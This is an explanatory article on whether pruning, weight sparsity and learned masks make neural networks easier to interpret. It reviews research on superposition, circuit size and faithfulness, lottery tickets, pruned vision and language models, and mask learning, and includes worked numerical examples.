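# Do Sparsity and Masking Make Neural Networks More Transparent? Width, Depth, Interpretability and Expressivity

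## What do width, depth, sparsity and masks mean, and how is transparency measured?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight, but people mostly cannot explain from the weights how the network gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out.

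One proposal for making networks more transparent is to remove most of their weights. A network with few connections leaves less to read, and the connections that remain might be the mechanism itself. The counter-argument is that the same width and depth that let networks compute complicated functions also hide how they do it. Both sides tend to conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a network is smaller, that a single behaviour (such as how a model decides to close a quotation mark) has a short description, and that we have a true description of what the whole network does. Someone can find a short description of one behaviour without shrinking the network, and neither a smaller network nor a short description of one behaviour guarantees a true description of the whole network.

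### Units, layers and transformers

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number coming into it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The function that matters most here is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

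Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers applied one after another. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Expressivity is the range of functions that a network of a given size can compute or approximate with some choice of weights, whether or not training would find those weights.

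Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes it as a shared communication channel. Each transformer layer adds to the stream in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. A head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, and the match between one position's query and another's key sets how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), an ordinary network of units like those above, processes each position's vector separately and adds its output. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the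 starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

A transformer's width usually means the length of its residual stream vector, whose entries are called channels, although its MLP layers are typically wider. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mostly trained models with eight layers and 2,048 channels.

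### Pruning, masks and two kinds of sparsity

Pruning removes weights or units from a network, usually those that seem to matter least. A common method is to delete the weights closest to zero, retrain the rest, and repeat. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that sets which weights, units or connections are switched off. It doesn't delete the original weights, so a researcher can remove the mask or try a different one for each behaviour.

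L0 is the number of nonzero entries in a list, so the L0 of (0.3, 0, −2, 0) is 2. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero. The sparsest models of Gao and colleagues have about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so their weight sparsity is roughly 99.9 per cent. Unlike L0, sparsity depends on the total number of weights. If a network has 1,000 nonzero weights out of 10,000, adding 90,000 zero weights raises its sparsity from 90 to 99 per cent but leaves the same number of nonzero weights to read.

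Activation sparsity is the share of units that output zero on a given input. It can be high even in a ReLU network with no zero weights, and which units output zero changes with the input. Mixture-of-experts models are the most likely to cause confusion, because a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, leaving most weights unused on any one input. Almost none of those weights are zero, so Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense, and anyone trying to interpret a whole model would still have to examine all of its weights.

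### Counting paths

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, three layers of 100 units and one output, and each unit connects to everything in the layer before it. Ignoring biases, it has 3 × 100 × 100 weights up to the third layer and 100 into the output, or 30,100 in total. A path runs from one input, through one unit in each layer, to the output. There are 100 choices at each of four steps, so the network has 100⁴ paths, or 100 million.

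If a mask leaves three incoming connections to each unit and to the output, 301 × 3 = 903 weights remain, or 3 per cent. The number of paths falls much further. Each of the output's three connections leads back to a unit with three of its own, and so on for four steps, so at most 3⁴ = 81 paths can carry a signal. On a particular input the number may be smaller, because a ReLU unit whose total is negative outputs zero and cuts every path through it. At most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 of the 903 remaining weights lie on a path to the output. The rest feed units that don't affect the output, so deleting them would not change it.

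Counting paths makes sense because, if the biases are zero, the output of a ReLU network is exactly a sum with one term for each open path. Each term is the input at the start of the path times the four weights along it. The mask reduces this sum from up to 100 million terms to 81.

We can't tell from the number of paths what any path means. Suppose every weight in the full network equals 1/100 and all the inputs are positive. Each unit then outputs the average of its inputs, and so does the whole network, so one line is enough to describe what all 100 million paths compute. The masked network has only 81 paths, but they might start from pixels scattered in no visible pattern and pass through units whose role nobody can name. We also can't tell from the count whether the masked network still does what the full one did.

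### Superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that, when features were sparse, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. "Sparse" has yet another meaning here, which is that each feature was absent from most inputs. This overlap is called superposition, and it rules out the more convenient arrangement of one unit per feature.

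The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three features in two dimensions. The features are arrows of equal length on a clock face, pointing to 3, 11 and 7 o'clock, so that each is 120 degrees from the others. The horizontal and vertical positions are the values of two units. A set of features is stored by adding up their arrows. A feature is read back by measuring how far the total points along that feature's arrow and applying ReLU.

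| Features present | Values of the two units | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 only | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two arrows each read −0.5. ReLU removes this interference, so the feature is recovered perfectly. When two features are present at equal strength, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel out, and no method can distinguish them from an empty input. The scheme works well only if features rarely occur together.

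The table also shows why single units become hard to interpret. The first unit changes with all three features, and the second changes with two. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

Superposition produces polysemantic units, but polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each on its own unit. Rotating the features by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the features' directions still don't overlap, and reversing the rotation recovers both features fully. They therefore define superposition in terms of directions, requiring that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Barez and colleagues add that superposition remains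 a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even in a network with more units than it needs.

Rotation also matters in practice because ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units. The residual stream has no such operation, so there is little reason to expect a single channel in an ordinary transformer to mean anything.

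Elhage and colleagues also conjectured that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. The hope behind weight-sparse models is largely based on this idea. A wide network with few connections might represent separately what a dense network combines, but how wide it would need to be is another question.

### Can a person follow the computation?

Researchers have not agreed on a measure of transparency, and the measures in use are not interchangeable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in a reasonable time. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need ten minutes for the 120 useful weights of the masked network above and about 42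 hours for the 30,100 weights of the full network.

Lipton pointed out that, by this test, a supposedly simple model, such as a very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees in order to pass the test. But someone can carry out all the arithmetic correctly and have no idea what it is for. Lipton's other notion, decomposability, is stricter on this point because it requires every input, weight and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation.

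### Do single units match human concepts?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) presents an automated way to answer a version of this question for image networks, where each unit produces a map of its activity across the picture. The method uses a collection of images in which people marked the regions showing concepts such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, it keeps the top 0.5 per cent of activations and compares the resulting patches with the regions marked for each concept. The score is intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, a low bar, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

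A unit that tracks something absent from the labelled images adds nothing to the score, even if a person could easily see what the unit means. The score is a count, so a layer with more units has more chances to raise it. The measure also depends on the unit axes. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to one layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer carried the same information and supported the same classifications.

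*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses human judgements instead of labels. Participants see nine reference images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least, then choose which of two new images excites it more. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent. An advantage of this method is that it tests people's predictions instead of asking whether an explanation looks good. Its weakness is that the new images come by default from the extremes of the unit's range. Scores fall sharply with less extreme images, so a high score may mean that people understand the unit's rare strong responses but little of its ordinary behaviour. The score also covers only one unit at a time and does not measure how well people understand the way units combine.

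Barez and colleagues propose a similar but broader test. People are given an explanation and asked to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and their accuracy is compared with that of people who had no explanation. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on who the participants are.

### Does a saliency map land on the object?

A saliency map assigns each pixel a relevance score for the network's decision. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compare such maps with a hand-drawn outline of the object in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total relevance that falls inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers.

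Both scores assume that relevance belongs on the object. A network that recognises boats by the water around them would score poorly even if its map were perfectly accurate. Object size also matters, since a map that spreads relevance evenly over the picture scores 0.6 on the first measure if the object fills 60 per cent of the frame. More seriously, the maps themselves may be unreliable. Barez and colleagues report that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's weights. Of all the measures here, these scores seem the least directly related to how a network computes.

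### How small is the circuit, and is it the right one?

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Gao and colleagues use its size as their main measure. They wrote 20 small tasks in the Python programming language, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they train a mask over nodes, which are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The mask switches a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training text, which is called mean ablation. They search for the smallest set of nodes that keeps the task loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 per cent on the right answer. They report circuit size as the number of edges, which are nonzero weights between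 the remaining nodes, averaged over the tasks.

Circuit sizes must be compared at the same loss, since any circuit can be made smaller if a higher loss is accepted. Even then, Gao and colleagues call size "only a proxy for interpretability", because a circuit with nine edges could still include nodes that nobody can describe. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation of its role in a single task may therefore describe the weight poorly.

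Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit or explanation matches what the full network does. Barez and colleagues set out two basic tests. Let M be the network's average performance on a behaviour. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything outside the circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full network})}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{circuit ablated})}{M(\text{full network})}$$

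If the full network scores 0.90, the circuit alone scores 0.81, and the network without the circuit scores 0.45, then sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 0.5. The circuit alone reaches 90% of the full score, but the rest of the network reaches half of it without the circuit, so the circuit is probably not a complete explanation of how the network does the task. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests on random sets of components the same size as the circuit, and checking separately how many of the inputs the circuit accounts for.

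The results of these tests depend heavily on what replaces an ablated value. Using an average removes variation that the network may depend on and can put the network in a state that no real input produces. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, requires among other things that any node outside the circuit can take the value it had on another, randomly chosen text without hurting the network's performance. Gao and colleagues found that requirement much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

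Activation patching, which swaps in values from a paired prompt, was easier to satisfy, but it missed part of the circuit in a task where the model had to remember whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching could not detect the part that copied the name.

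## Does pruning a trained network make it easier to understand?

Pruning can remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that those weights were unnecessary. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, describe three ways this might affect interpretability. It might stay the same until pruning starts to reduce accuracy, if weights that don't matter for the task also don't affect what the units represent. It might improve, if the network has learned a fairly simple function that the surplus weights obscure. Or it might get worse, because a large network has room to represent many concepts in a detectable way, and with fewer weights it may have to compress them.

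Pruning could make a network's connections easier to trace but its units harder to name. A study that measured only one of these effects would miss the trade-off.

### Iterative magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Frankle and Bau used a procedure from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*:

1. Give the network random starting weights, θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Find the trained weights closest to zero and build a mask, m, that switches them off.
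4. Set the surviving weights back to their values in θ₀, and return to step 2 with the mask in place.

If each round removes 20 per cent of the remaining weights, the share left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. That is 80 per cent after one round, 16.8 per cent after eight and 10.7 per cent after ten.

Step 4 is the unusual one, since ordinary pruning continues from the trained values. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from the same starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. In symbols, there is a mask m with few nonzero entries for which training can start from

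$$f(x;\, m \odot \theta_0)$$

and do as well as training from f(x; θ₀), where ⊙ multiplies each starting weight by its mask entry. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, tickets matched the original accuracy with only 3.6 per cent of the weights. When they kept the mask but drew new random starting weights, accuracy fell below the original with 21 per cent still in place. The pattern of connections was not enough by itself.

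The procedure failed on large networks until researchers changed step 4 to reset the weights to their values from early in training, which they call rewinding. Frankle and Bau used this version.

### Fewer connections, same units

They applied it to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, using three random initialisations. After each round they ran network dissection, which matches a unit's strongest activations to labelled regions of images, on the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of units that matched a concept and the number of different concepts both held steady until about 16.8 per cent of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy changed in much the same way and was about one percentage point below the original when 10 per cent of the weights remained. Concepts for whole objects and scenes were the most likely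 to disappear.

After pruning removed 89 per cent of the weights, nearly 80 per cent of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70 per cent of those matched the same concept as before. So roughly 56 per cent of the original concept units kept their concept, even though each round of pruning retrained the network from near the start of training.

Frankle and Bau concluded that pruning neither harms nor improves interpretability until accuracy suffers. I think this conclusion is too broad, because their method removed only connections and kept every unit. The argument that pruning harms interpretability depends on the network running short of room to represent concepts, but it still had 2,048 units available for this. The argument that pruning helps is largely that it leaves fewer connections to trace, which doesn't raise a score computed one unit at a time.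 Frankle and Bau noted that removing whole units might have a different effect.

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by deleting individual weights, whole filters (which are units) or input channels. They measured interpretability with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, an automated measure similar to the test in which people guess which of two images excites a unit more. The score had almost no correlation (0.092) with the share of the network removed.

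More strangely, networks with an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, could still score highly. Von Rad and Seuffert suggest imagining a network whose units mainly distinguish colours. Anyone could predict which images would activate its units, but the network would be almost useless as a classifier. The score can be an accurate measure of the units without showing anything about how a network reaches correct answers.

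A correlation close to zero could also arise if light pruning helps and heavy pruning then reverses the benefit. Cassano and colleagues report something like this for saliency maps, which they scored by how much of the map's relevance fell on the object in the picture. Accuracy and map scores both improved at 15 per cent sparsity in ResNet18 and at 25.8 per cent in ResNet50. Swin, an image transformer, improved partially at 50 per cent, but one of its scores got worse. They found no such level for ViT-B-32, another image transformer.

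These are modest amounts of pruning, and a network that has lost 15 per cent of its weights is hardly easier to read weight by weight. Cassano and colleagues also scored each network at many sparsity levels, so a peak at one of them could be due to chance. At higher sparsity, the ResNets' map scores tended to hold steady or rise while accuracy fell. In one example, as pruning went on, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tench as a sturgeon, then a chameleon, then a Komodo dragon, while the maps increasingly emphasised the texture of the scales and a net pattern. Relevance on the scales still counts as relevance on the fish, so a map can score well even when the label is wrong.

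### Is it the pruning or the retraining?

All these studies retrained at least some of their networks after pruning, and retraining alone can change a network's units. Li, Chen and Zhang (2018), in *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields*, attributed a loss of coherence in text-classification networks to retraining. For each unit in the top layer, they took the ten words most strongly correlated with its activity and used a separate model to measure how similar the words were in meaning. After pruning and retraining, the average similarity fell from 0.112 to 0.100 on Yelp reviews, from 0.163 to 0.155 on Yahoo questions and from 0.060 to 0.056 on news stories. It rose from 0.050 to 0.055 on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries.

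The explanation may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Li and colleagues tested neither a pruned network without retraining nor a dense network with the same extra training. The differences are also small. They built their own networks sparse from the start, by connecting units to groups of correlated inputs. These networks scored higher than dense ones on three of the four collections, so a network with few connections can at least have coherent units.

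### Do pruned networks split into modules?

Groups of units might be easier to understand than single ones. If a network consisted of nearly separate modules, a person could study each module alone and then work out how they combine. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in the weights. They treat the network as a graph in which units are points and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links, and use a clustering algorithm to divide the units into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ. The quality of the division is its normalised cut:

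$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here W is the total weight of the links leaving a group, and vol is the sum of the total link weights of the group's units. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's link weight that leads outside the group, so a lower value means a more modular network.

Sparse graphs are easier to cut, so pruning lowers this number even if the remaining connections are arranged at random. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with copies whose weights they shuffled within each layer. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports results for small networks with four hidden layers, pruned to 90 per cent sparsity and divided into four groups. The shares below are the paper's n-cuts divided by four, for networks trained without dropout (randomly switching units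 off during training).

| Training data | Link weight leaving its group | Same, after shuffling | Networks more modular than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| Random images, labels not learned | 52.3% | 52.0% | None |
| Random images, labels memorised | 47.0% | 50.2% | All |

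The networks for digits and clothing are mostly more modular than chance, but not by much. About half of the link weight leads out of each group, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Dropout made them more modular, and the share of link weight leading out of each group fell to 43 per cent for clothing.

The results on random images give the most reason to doubt that the modules are meaningful. Networks that failed to learn the labels were no more modular after pruning than shuffled networks. But networks that memorised arbitrary labels for 3,000 images of noise became as modular as those that recognised clothing. Modularity seems to come from learning something and then being pruned, whether or not what was learned has parts that a person could name.

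The effect also depends on the type of network. Filan and colleagues found that pruning did not raise modularity above the shuffled level in small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Larger convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 exceeded that level only with both pruning and dropout. Several standard ImageNet classifiers exceeded it without pruning.

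In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), much the same group of researchers, tested what such modules do. They switched off each group of units and compared the loss of accuracy with that from switching off random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of the groups mattered a lot for accuracy, although the typical group often did not. A single artificial image could usually excite a whole group more strongly than such an image could excite a random group, which suggests that the units in a group respond to related things in the input. But the groups did not correspond to the network's image classes. Hod and colleagues mainly studied networks in general, not pruned ones, and they caution that their tests can't identify what task a group performs.

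Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks out of two dense halves with a limited number of connections between them. The halves specialised only when those connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled, so visible modules in the weights are weak evidence of separate functions.

### Does pruning shrink the circuit behind a decision?

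*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared weights and computation in the same networks. Zhang pruned image transformers using magnitude pruning and Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input size. Zhang also included a dense network with the same extra training but no pruning, the control missing from the work of Li and colleagues.

The weights did become more modular. Pruning with Wanda widened the gap between the network and its shuffled copies from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70 per cent sparsity and to 1.03 at 90 per cent.

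Zhang then trained a mask to find the circuit for each of 100 image classes, keeping as few nodes as possible while preserving the network's own decision about the class. Zhang compared the sizes only of circuits that matched their networks equally well. The average circuit in the original network contained about 11,000 of the 74,160 nodes, or 15 per cent. Circuits in the Wanda-pruned networks were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. Circuits for different classes also overlapped at least as much after pruning as before.

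The pruned circuits contained about a third as many weights at 70 per cent sparsity and a ninth as many at 90 per cent, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Their share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Someone reading such a circuit would have fewer connections to follow but would still have to explain about 11,000 nodes.

To check whether these circuits were artefacts of the search, Zhang pruned a network without retraining it and then restored some of the deleted weights. Restoring weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere, so the circuits do contain what the class depends on. The finding that pruned circuits are larger is less certain. When Zhang replaced the removed nodes' activity with values from other images instead of averages, the difference in size disappeared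 for one network at 90 per cent sparsity. No variation that Zhang tried made the pruned circuits clearly smaller.

In the control network, extra training alone changed the scores for single units and saliency maps about as much as pruning did. Any study that compares a retrained pruned network only with the original may therefore be measuring the effect of the retraining.

### Pruned language models

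Several 2026 studies of language models avoid that problem by not retraining after pruning, though this leaves the models damaged. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed whole attention heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They tested a behaviour that earlier researchers had traced to a circuit of 26 heads. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

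Removing the 30 per cent of MLP neurons with the smallest weights left all 26 heads in the circuit in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent. The name movers still copied names, but now they copied the wrong ones. One put 60 per cent of its attention on John and 12 per cent on Mary. Someone who checked only that every head had survived would have wrongly concluded that the old explanation still held.

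Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, was a poor warning sign. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in this model, but it rose further, to 140.1, in a model that had lost 30 per cent of its heads at random and did better on the names. In another case, removing half of the heads by size eliminated the circuit's output end and left the model close to guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka consider that failure less dangerous because the missing parts are easy to notice.

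Other researchers have asked whether interpretability tools still work after pruning. The tool in question is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, took SAEs made for the original models and applied them to pruned ones. They prove that the added error has an upper limit that grows with the average change in a layer's output,

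$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W\, x \rVert^2\right]$$

where ΔW is the change in the weights and x is the layer's input. Magnitude pruning ignores x. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with inputs of around 10, and another is 0.3 with inputs of around 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first, which changes the output by about 1, whereas Wanda deletes the second, which changes it by about 0.3.

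The experiments supported this. One test measures how well switching off chosen features removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 0.305 to 0.130 after magnitude pruning removed half of the weights, but only to 0.240 with Wanda. A general measure of how well the SAE preserved the model's predictions fell only from 0.989 to 0.964 with magnitude pruning, so it did not reflect most of the damage. Gupte and colleagues were testing whether SAEs trained before pruning still work afterward. A pruned model could fail that test and still be easy to interpret with a new SAE.

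Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, did train new SAEs on pruned models. When Wanda removed 60 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, the model became easier to describe but broken, like the useless GoogLeNets. The share of variation that the SAE failed to capture fell from 37 to 24 per cent, while the model's perplexity rose from 64 to more than 110,000, so it could no longer predict text usefully.

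Borobia and colleagues also matched features between the original and pruned models. Rare features survived much better than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30 per cent of Gemma 3's weights, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15 per cent of the most common fifth. The researchers suggest that pruning preserves specialised information. However, switching off the best-preserved features changed the models' predictions about as much as switching off the worst-preserved ones. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts also shared fewer than 4 per cent of their features by the same matching test. It is therefore hard to tell how much a feature's survival depends on the language model and how much on the way the SAE was set up.

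### What pruning selects for

Magnitude pruning keeps large weights, Wanda keeps weights that carry large signals, and retraining adjusts the remaining weights to do the task better. None of these steps favours a unit with one meaning over a unit with several, or a decision that passes through 100 units over one that passes through 10,000. If a unit mixes two unrelated features and both are useful, pruning does not push the network to separate them, and separating them might even take more weights.

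It also matters that pruning comes after training. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found evidence that winning tickets return to the same regions of weight settings when retrained, and concluded that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found them without training the dense network first. If so, a pruned network is probably something like a trimmed copy of the dense network's solution, including any overlap between features. This would help explain why so many of ResNet-50's units kept their concepts. It also means that these experiments provide little evidence about networks that have few connections while they are still learning what to represent.

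## What can a learned mask show about a trained network?

A learned mask is trained to find parts of a network that can carry out a chosen behaviour, such as adding two numbers, rather than to make the model smaller. Magnitude pruning and Wanda, by contrast, select weights to delete without targeting any one behaviour. Learning a mask also avoids the retraining problem that complicates many pruning studies, because only the mask changes and the weights stay frozen at their trained values.

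### How to learn a mask

Nobody can try every mask, since even 100 parts allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers instead use gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks in the first place, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that lowers a loss. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, apply it to individual weights as follows:

1. Freeze the network and give each weight a score, which starts high enough that the weight has a 90 per cent chance of staying.
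2. Add random noise to each score and squash the result into a number s between 0 and 1. Set the weight's gate, b, to 1 if s is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each weight by its gate, run the masked network on examples of the chosen task, and measure the loss.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss plus a penalty for keeping weights, and return to step 2.
5. When training ends, drop the noise and keep the weights whose chance of staying is above one half.

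The general form of the objective is

$$\min_{\text{scores}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\, b \odot w),\, y)\big] + \lambda \sum_i P(b_i = 1)$$

where L is the task loss, w the frozen weights, and the sum the expected number of parts kept. The constant λ is the price of keeping one part. Csordás and colleagues penalise the sum of the scores instead, which has a similar effect.

Step 2 makes the scores hard to train by gradient descent, which adjusts each score according to how the loss responds to a small change in it. A small change usually leaves the gate where it was, so the slope is zero. The straight-through estimator runs the network with b but calculates the adjustment as if the gate were s, which changes smoothly. The hard concrete gate instead stretches s to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts it off at 0 and 1. An s of 0.05 then gives a gate of exactly 0, while an s of 0.5 gives a half-open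 gate with a usable slope. The half-open gates are set to 0 or 1 at the end. If they could stay partly open, the mask could rescale weights and build a function that the network never had.

### A mask on three units

Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, a and b, and has two tasks: to output the larger number and to output the difference between them. Three hidden units are enough:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$$

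$$\text{larger} = h_1 + h_3, \qquad \text{difference} = h_1 + h_2$$

The mask has one gate per unit, and a closed gate sets its unit to zero. The training examples are (5, 2) and (2, 5), the loss is the average squared error on the "larger" task, and λ is 0.5.

| Units kept | "Larger" output for (5, 2) and (2, 5) | "Difference" output | Loss plus penalty for "larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
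| h₁ and h₃ | 5 and 5 | 3 and 0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 14.5 + 1.0 = 15.5 |
| h₃ only | 2 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 |

The best mask keeps h₁ and h₃, and gradient descent can find it. The unit h₂ has no connection to the "larger" output, so only the penalty acts on its score, and the score keeps falling. If the noise happens to switch off h₁ on the input (5, 2), the output is 2 instead of 5. The slope of the squared error with respect to the gate of h₁ is then 2 × (2 − 5) × 3 = −18, so gradient descent raises the score of h₁.

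The learned mask depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. If λ is above 4.5, the penalty for keeping h₁ is larger than the error it prevents, so the best mask keeps only h₃ and the masked network always returns the second number. The best mask is the same at any positive λ if every training example has the larger number second. Replacing closed units with their averages instead of zero also changes the result. The averages of h₁ and h₃ over the two examples are 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to 5, the right answer for both examples, so a mask that keeps nothing would have zero loss.

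A successful mask therefore supports only the conclusion that the kept parts are enough to do the task, on inputs like the training examples, when everything else takes the values the researcher chose. It doesn't follow that the full network relies on those parts, or that no other set would work as well.

### The same function learned twice

The studies that established this method, between 2020 and 2024, used models that are now mostly of historical interest, but their designs are still in use. Csordás and colleagues asked whether a network that needs the same function in two places learns it once and reuses it. They trained networks to compute both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum, with separate inputs and outputs for the two pairs. They then learned a mask for each sum and tested the network both with the mask and with its inverse, which removes exactly the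 weights the mask keeps.

| Weights in use | Feedforward network: a + b | c + d | LSTM (a recurrent network): a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Random guessing would score 1 per cent. Removing the weights for one sum barely affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. They could have used the same weights for both sums, since the researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time and nothing fixed when the LSTM computed each sum. When the tasks were addition and multiplication on the same inputs and outputs, the masks overlapped more in the outer layers and less in the hidden ones. Sharing seemed to depend more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether the operations were alike.

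The inverse test works well only when two tasks share no part of the network. In the three-unit network, inverting the "larger" mask leaves only h₂, which gives the correct difference only when the second number is larger. This partial failure could be mistaken for evidence that the two tasks use one mechanism, though they share only one unit.

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks learn general rules. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then learned masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did badly on longer "jump" commands, although the examples still included other verbs with "twice" and similar words. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for jumping. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the networks had weights for particular combinations instead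 of reusable rules. This is plausible but not certain, because the masks were learned with a penalty for keeping weights, which could remove a general rule if a shortcut handles the same examples with fewer weights.

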